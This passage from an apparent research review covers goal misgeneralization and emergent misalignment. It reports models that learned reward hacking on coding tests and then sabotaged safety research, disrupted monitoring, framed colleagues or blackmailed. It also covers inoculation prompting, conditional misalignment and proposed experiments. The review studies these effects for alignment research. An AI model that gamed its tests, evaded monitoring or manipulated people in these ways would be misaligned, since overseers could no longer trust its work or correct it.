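The red cross starts its stage with a value of 0.60, because the agent already values red. Only 0.83 remains to be learned, so the value of crosses rises to just over a third of what it would otherwise have been. On these figures, the agent should slightly prefer a red diamond (1.67) to the red cross (1.43) it trained on last. The fitted model starts its values slightly below zero, which changes the figures but not the pattern.

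The method uses 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. Its average error (KL divergence) was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for random guessing, 0.204 for a version that considered only the last goal, and 0.153 for one that ignored the order of the training stages. An agent's history clearly matters, but the order of its goals usually adds little. When Brown and Young fitted the method to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the two-stage agents much better than chance. The study used only one kind of network and one run per training sequence.

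If pretrained language models learn in a similar way, rewarding gold on the left should teach them little about the left side, while rewarding mold there should teach them a lot about it and leave much of their preference for gold in place. No one appears to have tested this prediction in a language model.

### When the old goal becomes a distractor

In the two-stage mazes without distractors, the old goal object was absent from the second stage, so a preference for it never reduced the agent's reward. *ASPECT* (Palattuparambil, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) tested what happens when the old object remains, also with agents that had no language and no pretraining. In a three-dimensional world, an agent learned to pick up a blue box. The target then became a yellow duck, and the blue box stayed as a distractor. In a flat grid world, the target changed from a red ball to a purple box, again with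 the old target left in place.

| Average picks out of 10 | New target, 3D world | Old target, 3D world | New target, grid | Old target, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 2.8 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 7.2 |
| Limited retraining | 5.6 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Full retraining | 9.8 | 0.0 | 9.8 | 0.0 |

The first row is weaker evidence of persistence than the retraining rows, because the agents had received no sign that the goal had changed and so had no reason to leave the blue box alone. In retraining, the old preference disappeared quickly once it was no longer rewarded, well before the agents had mastered the new target. They also took longer to learn the new target than in a similar task without the old one, where the same limited retraining produced 8.0 and 7.2 correct picks.

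Palattuparambil and colleagues designed a method that avoids retraining the agent. A language model rewrites a description of the scene so that the duck becomes a blue box, and a second network generates the matching image for the agent. This raised correct picks to 8.4 and 9.0. The method works by making the new target look like the old one, so the agent still prefers blue boxes.

Together with the coloured shapes, these results suggest that an old preference survives where the new training never tests it. Language models may be especially prone to this. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that language models forget less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning, because in reinforcement learning they train on their own outputs. Forgetting less is usually an advantage, but it also means a model rewarded for seeking mold in a maze could easily keep its associations with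 gold everywhere else.

### Training on boards that separate the cues

The obvious remedy is to include boards with gold on the right. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied how many such boards an agent needs. If the highest possible score is 1 and a fraction α of boards distinguish the two goals, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most α on average. Training that stops within ε of the best score can therefore produce an agent with the wrong goal whenever α is no larger than ε. For example, if 1% of boards have gold on the right, an agent that always goes left still scores at least 99% of the maximum.

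The researchers trained networks from scratch, without language, on three maze games. In the first, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the top-left corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. The third was a version of Langosco and colleagues' key-and-chest game, again with more chests than keys in most training levels. In the corner and key games, ordinary training on randomly generated levels produced the intended goal only when about 10% of levels distinguished it from the unintended one. In the dish game, about 1% was enough. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough to greatly reduce the problem, so no single percentage is safe for every game.

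Their alternative is to search for the boards on which the agent does worst compared with what was possible:

regret = best possible score on a board − the agent's score

In minimax regret training, an adversary looks for boards where the agent has high regret, while the agent learns to reduce it. If the agent heads left when the gold is on the right, its regret is high and the adversary supplies more boards like it. An agent that takes the best route on every board has no regret, so an agent within ε of the minimax optimum has a regret of at most ε on each board. Its average regret therefore can't exceed ε, however the mix of boards changes.

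In practice, the adversary has to find high-regret levels and estimate the best possible score on them. One method stored these levels, and a stronger one also edited them. All versions learned the intended goal in the corner game when 1% of levels separated the goals. The strongest version, which calculated the best score exactly, was robust in all three games even when only 1 level in 100,000 separated them. When no levels did, the adversary could help only if its edits could create some.

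In the key game, when the best possible score was unknown, the researchers substituted the highest score the agent had ever reached on that level. High scores were rare on levels with few chests, so the estimated regret was too low, and the editing method did worse than ordinary training. A language model that almost never steps on mold could cause the same failure. If only mold gives reward and the model has never tried it, its best score so far equals its usual score, the estimated regret is zero, and the adversary discards the boards that would counter the model's prior against mold. In a small maze, a designer can avoid this by calculating the best score directly.

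The guarantee also covers only boards the adversary can generate, and it assumes the reward is correct on them. It would rule out a preference for gold in the maze if that preference reduced reward, but it wouldn't stop a model from choosing gold in a shop or a story, or from picking up objects when doing so doesn't reduce reward, like the useless keys in the mazes of Arghal and colleagues.

### Making a cue useless

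Another approach keeps the misleading cue but makes it uninformative. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Making Bias Non-Predictive* with reward-trained language models, mainly Qwen3-4B. They added claims such as "90% of people choose X" to two-option questions, and the claim supported the right answer half the time. The model received a bonus for answering correctly when the claim was wrong, a penalty for following a wrong claim, and no bonus for agreeing with a correct one.

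On subjects outside the training set, accuracy with misleading claims rose from 70.1% to 83.3%. The balance of correct and misleading claims in training was essential. When the claim was always wrong in training, the model learned to distrust it and stuck to its original choice in only 71% of cases where the claim was correct, down from 90% before training. By analogy, training a model only on boards where mold beats gold could teach it to avoid gold, which would be a new bias. A designer could instead let gold win on half the boards and mold on the other half, with a sign on each board showing which one wins.

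Balance was not enough either. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the results were indistinguishable from the untrained model's, so much of the effect came from the extra penalty. A designer has to know the cue in advance to set such a penalty, which is feasible for two named tiles but difficult for the thousands of associations a model brings to a realistic environment.

The resistance carried over to irrelevant information that was absent from training, and slightly to claims from experts, but not to the order of the options. Training against gold and mold might therefore also weaken the influence of other pleasant and unpleasant words without reducing a preference for the left side. Even if the training fully succeeded, the model could still associate gold with good things, because the reward doesn't penalise that association.

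Correcting a model afterwards may be harder than balancing its training from the start. Mishra and colleagues gave their biased models 200 more training steps with shuffled answers. Some recovered on the mathematics questions, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still picked A on about 84% of MMLU questions, compared with 24% to 32% for models trained on shuffled answers throughout. Qwen2.5-1.5B also still chose killing over honest work in 70% of samples when killing was option A.

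## Does the meaning of a rewarded act change what spreads beyond the task?

Acts have associations too. Passing a test by solving the problem suggests diligence, while tampering with the grader suggests dishonesty. Experiments on cheating are the closest research on large models has come to the missing gold-and-mold test, because researchers can keep the reward the same and change only how the prompt presents the rewarded act.

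Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task the score was meant to measure. Çağatan and Zhao's boat, which repeatedly crossed the same arrow instead of completing laps, is a mild example. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow subject makes a model behave badly outside it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) counts bad behaviour as emergent misalignment only if it appears in response to prompts outside the training subject, its content also lies outside that subject, and it reflects a real change in behaviour and not just a damaged model.

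### Anthropic's coding tasks

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told pretrained models how to cheat on coding tasks, through either hints in the prompt or invented documents added to the training text. They then trained the models with rewards on coding tasks from Anthropic's own model development, where the cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat also behaved worse on tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. They cooperated with malicious people, reasoned about harmful goals and tried to sabotage safety research.

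In another version, the training prompt presented the cheating as acceptable. The models still cheated and earned the reward, but misalignment on the other tests fell by 75 to 90%, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment*. This technique is called inoculation prompting, which Anthropic describes as explicitly requesting an undesired behaviour in the training prompts and leaving the request out afterwards.

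MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that pretraining links cheating with misalignment in general, and that the approving prompt interrupts this link. If so, rewarding cheating normally strengthens other traits that pretraining associates with cheaters, but does so much less when the user asked for the cheating.

Repairing the models afterwards was less successful. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models worked as agents. Similarly, the old preferences in Brown and Young's coloured-shape mazes survived where later training never tested them.

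### Attempts with open models

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly, because Anthropic has not released its training tasks or Claude's weights. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute published the first open reproduction, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, in March 2026. They trained two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models using reinforcement learning on programming problems.

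The first half of the result held. With hints in the prompt, all four models learned to cheat in most settings, even though the prompt told them not to. With documents instead of hints, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The spread to other behaviour was much less consistent. In the four most misaligned runs with hints, misaligned responses averaged about 6% to 10% over the four tests with published results. (The researchers' own averages, 4.0% to 6.4%, appear to count two further tests as zero.) Most of these responses came from two workplace scenarios, one where the model could disrupt a planned monitoring system and one where it could frame a colleague for misconduct. One document-trained model framed the colleague in 65% of samples but gave misaligned answers to a standard set of open questions only 2.5% of the time. Averages hide such differences, and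 *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* warns that two models with the same overall rate can be misaligned in entirely different ways.

The benefit of reframing did not clearly hold either. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo-7B with six versions of the prompt, ranging from requesting the cheating to condemning it. Models trained with prompts that approved of cheating had the highest misalignment rates in the two workplace scenarios, the opposite of Anthropic's result. But each version had only one run, and all six used a KL penalty, which later runs suggested may reduce misalignment.

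In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (June 2026), Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120B and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning on varied coding tasks, without hints or documents about cheating. Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning first. They also cheated more on some unfamiliar tasks, but their scores on broader tests of misalignment hardly changed. Both did become misaligned under supervised training on bad examples, so they are capable of it.

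Yudelson and Ivanov also tested the opposite framing with a prompt that called cheating a clear sign of a misaligned model. Rewards dropped and then recovered, and the broader tests still showed no spread of misconduct. This is weak evidence against the idea that a bad label is enough to make misconduct spread, because they introduced the prompt after the model had learned to cheat, and the model's reasoning never mentioned it.

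*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) provides the clearest support from an open model. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B with GRPO on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that an honest solution would usually fail. The prompt contained hints about cheating. They scored misalignment from 0 to 1 by averaging ten measures, including how often the model blackmailed someone or framed a colleague. Misalignment rose clearly in runs that learned to cheat, but not in runs that didn't. When the prompt also stated that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the models still cheated, but their misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that had never learned to cheat.

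| Reward-trained open models | Learned to cheat | Misalignment elsewhere | Effect of changing the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues: Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Yes, with hints | Some, inconsistent | No clear benefit from approval |
| Yudelson and Ivanov: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5 | Yes | Almost none | Condemnation had no effect |
| Jose and Stastny: Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Clear increase | Approval prevented most of it |

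These studies differ in too many ways to tell yet why the spread appears in some and not in others. Golechha and colleagues suggest that weaker open models may associate cheating with immorality less strongly than Claude does. Researchers could check this before training with a version of the word-association tests used for connotations. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post also reports that several earlier attempts failed and went unpublished, so published results may overstate how common the effect is.

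### Documents that approve of cheating

If the rewarded act's associations matter, changing them before reward training should change what spreads beyond the task. Jose and Stastny tried this by first training Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of cheating, defended it in debates and approved of its own cheating solutions.

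After reward training, this model was nevertheless more misaligned than the one that had read no such documents. The four document-trained runs had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five ordinary cheating runs. Part of the difference existed before reward training, because the documents alone had raised misalignment in the blackmail scenario. The document-trained runs were still more misaligned when that scenario was excluded. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the existing link between cheating and misalignment even as they changed the model's stated opinion.

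A second set of about 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. Llama had no strong association between cheating and this view, since learning to cheat did not normally change its answers to moral questions. After training on these documents and then learning to cheat, it gave significantly more answers based on consequences. Neither step had much effect alone.

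This experiment is probably the best evidence that an act's associations can determine what spreads when the act is rewarded. The reward was for cheating on code, the moral questions were about something else, and the documents supplied the only known link between them. The experiment is also evidence that adding an association is easier than removing one, at least with this amount of text, though it used one model and one set of tasks, so the asymmetry may not be general. For objects, what a model says about an object may not predict the effects of rewarding it. A designer could train a model to praise mold, and rewarding mold could still have the effects of its older associations.

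### Numbers, tastes and unpleasant answers

The remaining evidence on meaning comes from supervised training of large pretrained models, without rewards. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. The model then gave harmful advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. Another version of the training data kept the same answers but changed the requests, so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class. Training on this version produced no broad misalignment on the standard tests, so the effect depended on the request.

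Their "evil numbers" experiment replaced the code with lists of numbers. The user asked the model to continue a list, and the example answers favoured numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Numbers can't harm anyone, but the trained model still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, mainly when the questions were formatted like the training prompts. This is an early case of what Dubiński and colleagues call conditional misalignment.

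The meaning of the numbers may not fully explain this result, which at first seems the closest to gold and mold. A model instructed to be evil produced the numbers, and later work on "subliminal learning" found that a model can pick up another model's traits from hidden patterns in that other model's output. A stronger test would use both bad numbers chosen by a person and ordinary numbers produced by the model instructed to be evil.

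Woodruff's *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* avoided most of this problem. The training examples were answers to questions about taste in subjects such as music and architecture, written by a model that had not been told to misbehave. Training on unpopular tastes led GPT-4.1 to give misaligned answers to the usual questions 15.9% of the time. Training on popular tastes, expressed in the same contexts and with the same force, had a notably smaller effect. The pattern also appeared in Qwen2.5-32B.

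Liking an unpopular style of music harms nobody, so the broad effect can't come from copying harmful acts. One explanation is that the model treats the answers as evidence about the speaker. Someone who cheerfully names the worst music they can think of may be trying to provoke, and a provocative character might also give shocking answers about other subjects. Commenters on the post proposed testing this by having the speaker express the same tastes sheepishly, or by having the questions ask for an unpopular opinion. If provocation is the cause, the effect should shrink in both cases.

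*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* describes a small experiment that trained GPT-4.1-nano on 200 harmless answers mentioning excrement, for example as something found on a pavement. The model occasionally gave dangerous advice afterwards, much more often than a control model trained on normal answers to the same questions. However, the excrement answers were also harder for the model to predict. Its initial training error was about twice as high as the control's, so its weights probably changed more. Another experimenter rewrote the answers in mystical language, which was even harder to predict, and found less misalignment, so unpredictability is unlikely to be the whole cause. But the experiment can't separate the effect of an unpleasant object from that of an unpleasant speaker, because a person who keeps bringing up excrement seems odd whatever its connotation.

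### A change of meaning or a condition

An approving prompt might work without changing what cheating means to the model. The model could learn to misbehave only when that prompt is present, and so look well behaved in tests that omit it. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* examines this possibility in seven supervised set-ups. In several of them, an irrelevant sentence in the training prompt, such as a fact about Venus or honey, also reduced the unwanted behaviour. In the insecure-code set-up, replacing a fixed approving prompt with many paraphrases removed its benefit, although the meaning stayed the same. The study used fairly small models with one run per condition. It concludes that this conditional learning explains part of the effect, but that the prompt's content explains most of it when the technique works well.

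Restoring the training prompt during testing helps distinguish the two. In *flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment*, a model learned bad medical advice under the meaningless prompt "FLAMINGO BURRITO". Without the prompt, it behaved almost normally on other subjects, but with the prompt it was as misaligned as a model trained in the ordinary way. A model trained with a prompt that requested bad medical advice showed no significant misalignment with or without that prompt. This is only weak support for a real change of meaning, because a prompt that requests exactly the answers in the training data may leave the model with almost nothing to learn, and the comparison had only one run per prompt.

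Dubiński and colleagues found hidden misalignment in many such models. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code for "educational" purposes gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions had a similar educational framing. GPT-4o showed very little of this effect. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. With that prompt restored, 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on another model's answers, and 11.6% if it had trained on its own. Written reasoning in the training examples also reduced misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time after training with the reasoning, and 6.3% after training on the same examples without it.

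Hidden conditions may be weaker in Anthropic's runs, because reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers and those runs included reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning. The reduction of 75 to 90% comes from tests without the approving prompt, so it doesn't measure how much misalignment remained when the prompt was present.

The Llama experiment gives some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. The ordinary cheating runs also trained with a distinctive, fixed prompt, which contained the hints, yet misalignment spread beyond it. The approving sentence must therefore have added something that a fixed prompt alone did not. It could still have been an especially effective condition, which Jose and Stastny could check by restoring the sentence in their tests.

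A third explanation is that if something else already supplies a bad trait during training, there is little pressure on the model to learn it. This requires neither a new meaning for the act nor a condition attached to the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) tests this by replacing the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that carries the unwanted trait and stays fixed during supervised training. Adapters carrying the unwanted trait suppressed it best, adapters carrying an unrelated trait helped somewhat, and random adapters of the same size did nothing. The partial effect of unrelated traits suggests that conditions play a part. The success of the matching adapters shows that suppression doesn't require text explaining why the behaviour is acceptable, so the success of approving prompts is weaker evidence that the model has reinterpreted the act.

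### Character or similarity

Researchers also disagree about how bad behaviour spreads when nothing contains it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, identifies an internal "toxic persona" feature that mediates the spread in models trained on deliberately wrong synthetic answers, which supports the idea that a model generalizes from an act to a character. The feature was not very active in models trained on flawed answers written by people. Those models also scored as misaligned, but they were often incoherent, and the researchers think this was probably a different effect.

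Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against the character explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They found that trained models gave more evil answers to test questions that were closer to the training examples in the untrained model's representations. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They also found no general direction for misalignment that carried over from one trained model to another. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise report that a model's activations before narrow training could predict which questions it would later answer badly.

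Both findings come from supervised training and are compatible with a large role for the prior. The model's representations before that training determine which questions count as close, and they may already group texts by the kind of person who would write them. If so, similarity would describe how character associations spread and would not be an alternative explanation.

Simplicity may also affect what spreads beyond the task. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn to misbehave only on the training subject, but that misbehaving in general is a more stable and efficient solution. The rule "be bad" is simpler than "be bad about medicine", as long as the model already has a general representation of being bad.

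### From acts to objects

Stepping on a mold tile for points implies very little about the player's character. If reward affects behavior beyond the task through what an act implies about character, rewarding mold could teach a model to seek mold in mazes without making it dishonest or cruel elsewhere, even though the word is unpleasant. Rewarding the model for telling users that mold is delightful might have broader effects, as unpopular tastes did in Woodruff's experiment. The word's unpleasantness could still affect behavior outside the maze if the tile became tied to a general good–bad axis like the one in the emoji maze.

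An experiment could separate the effect of the object from that of the conduct by varying them independently. In two mazes, the model would collect gold, which belongs to nobody in one and is stolen from another player in the other. In two more, it would either remove mold from a neighbour's kitchen or put mold there. The four mazes would have identical boards, moves and rewards, and differ only in their descriptions. If conduct determines what spreads, stealing gold and planting mold should make the model behave worse on unrelated tests. If the object's connotation determines it, both mold mazes should have that effect. The researchers would need several wordings of each description, and they would have to run the unrelated tests with and without the description to detect changes in behaviour that appear only when it is present.

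Rewarding outright cheating had little or no broad effect on GPT-OSS-120B, so finding no effect of stolen gold in that model would mean little. Llama-3.3-70B would be a better model to start with, since rewarding it for cheating did change its behaviour elsewhere.
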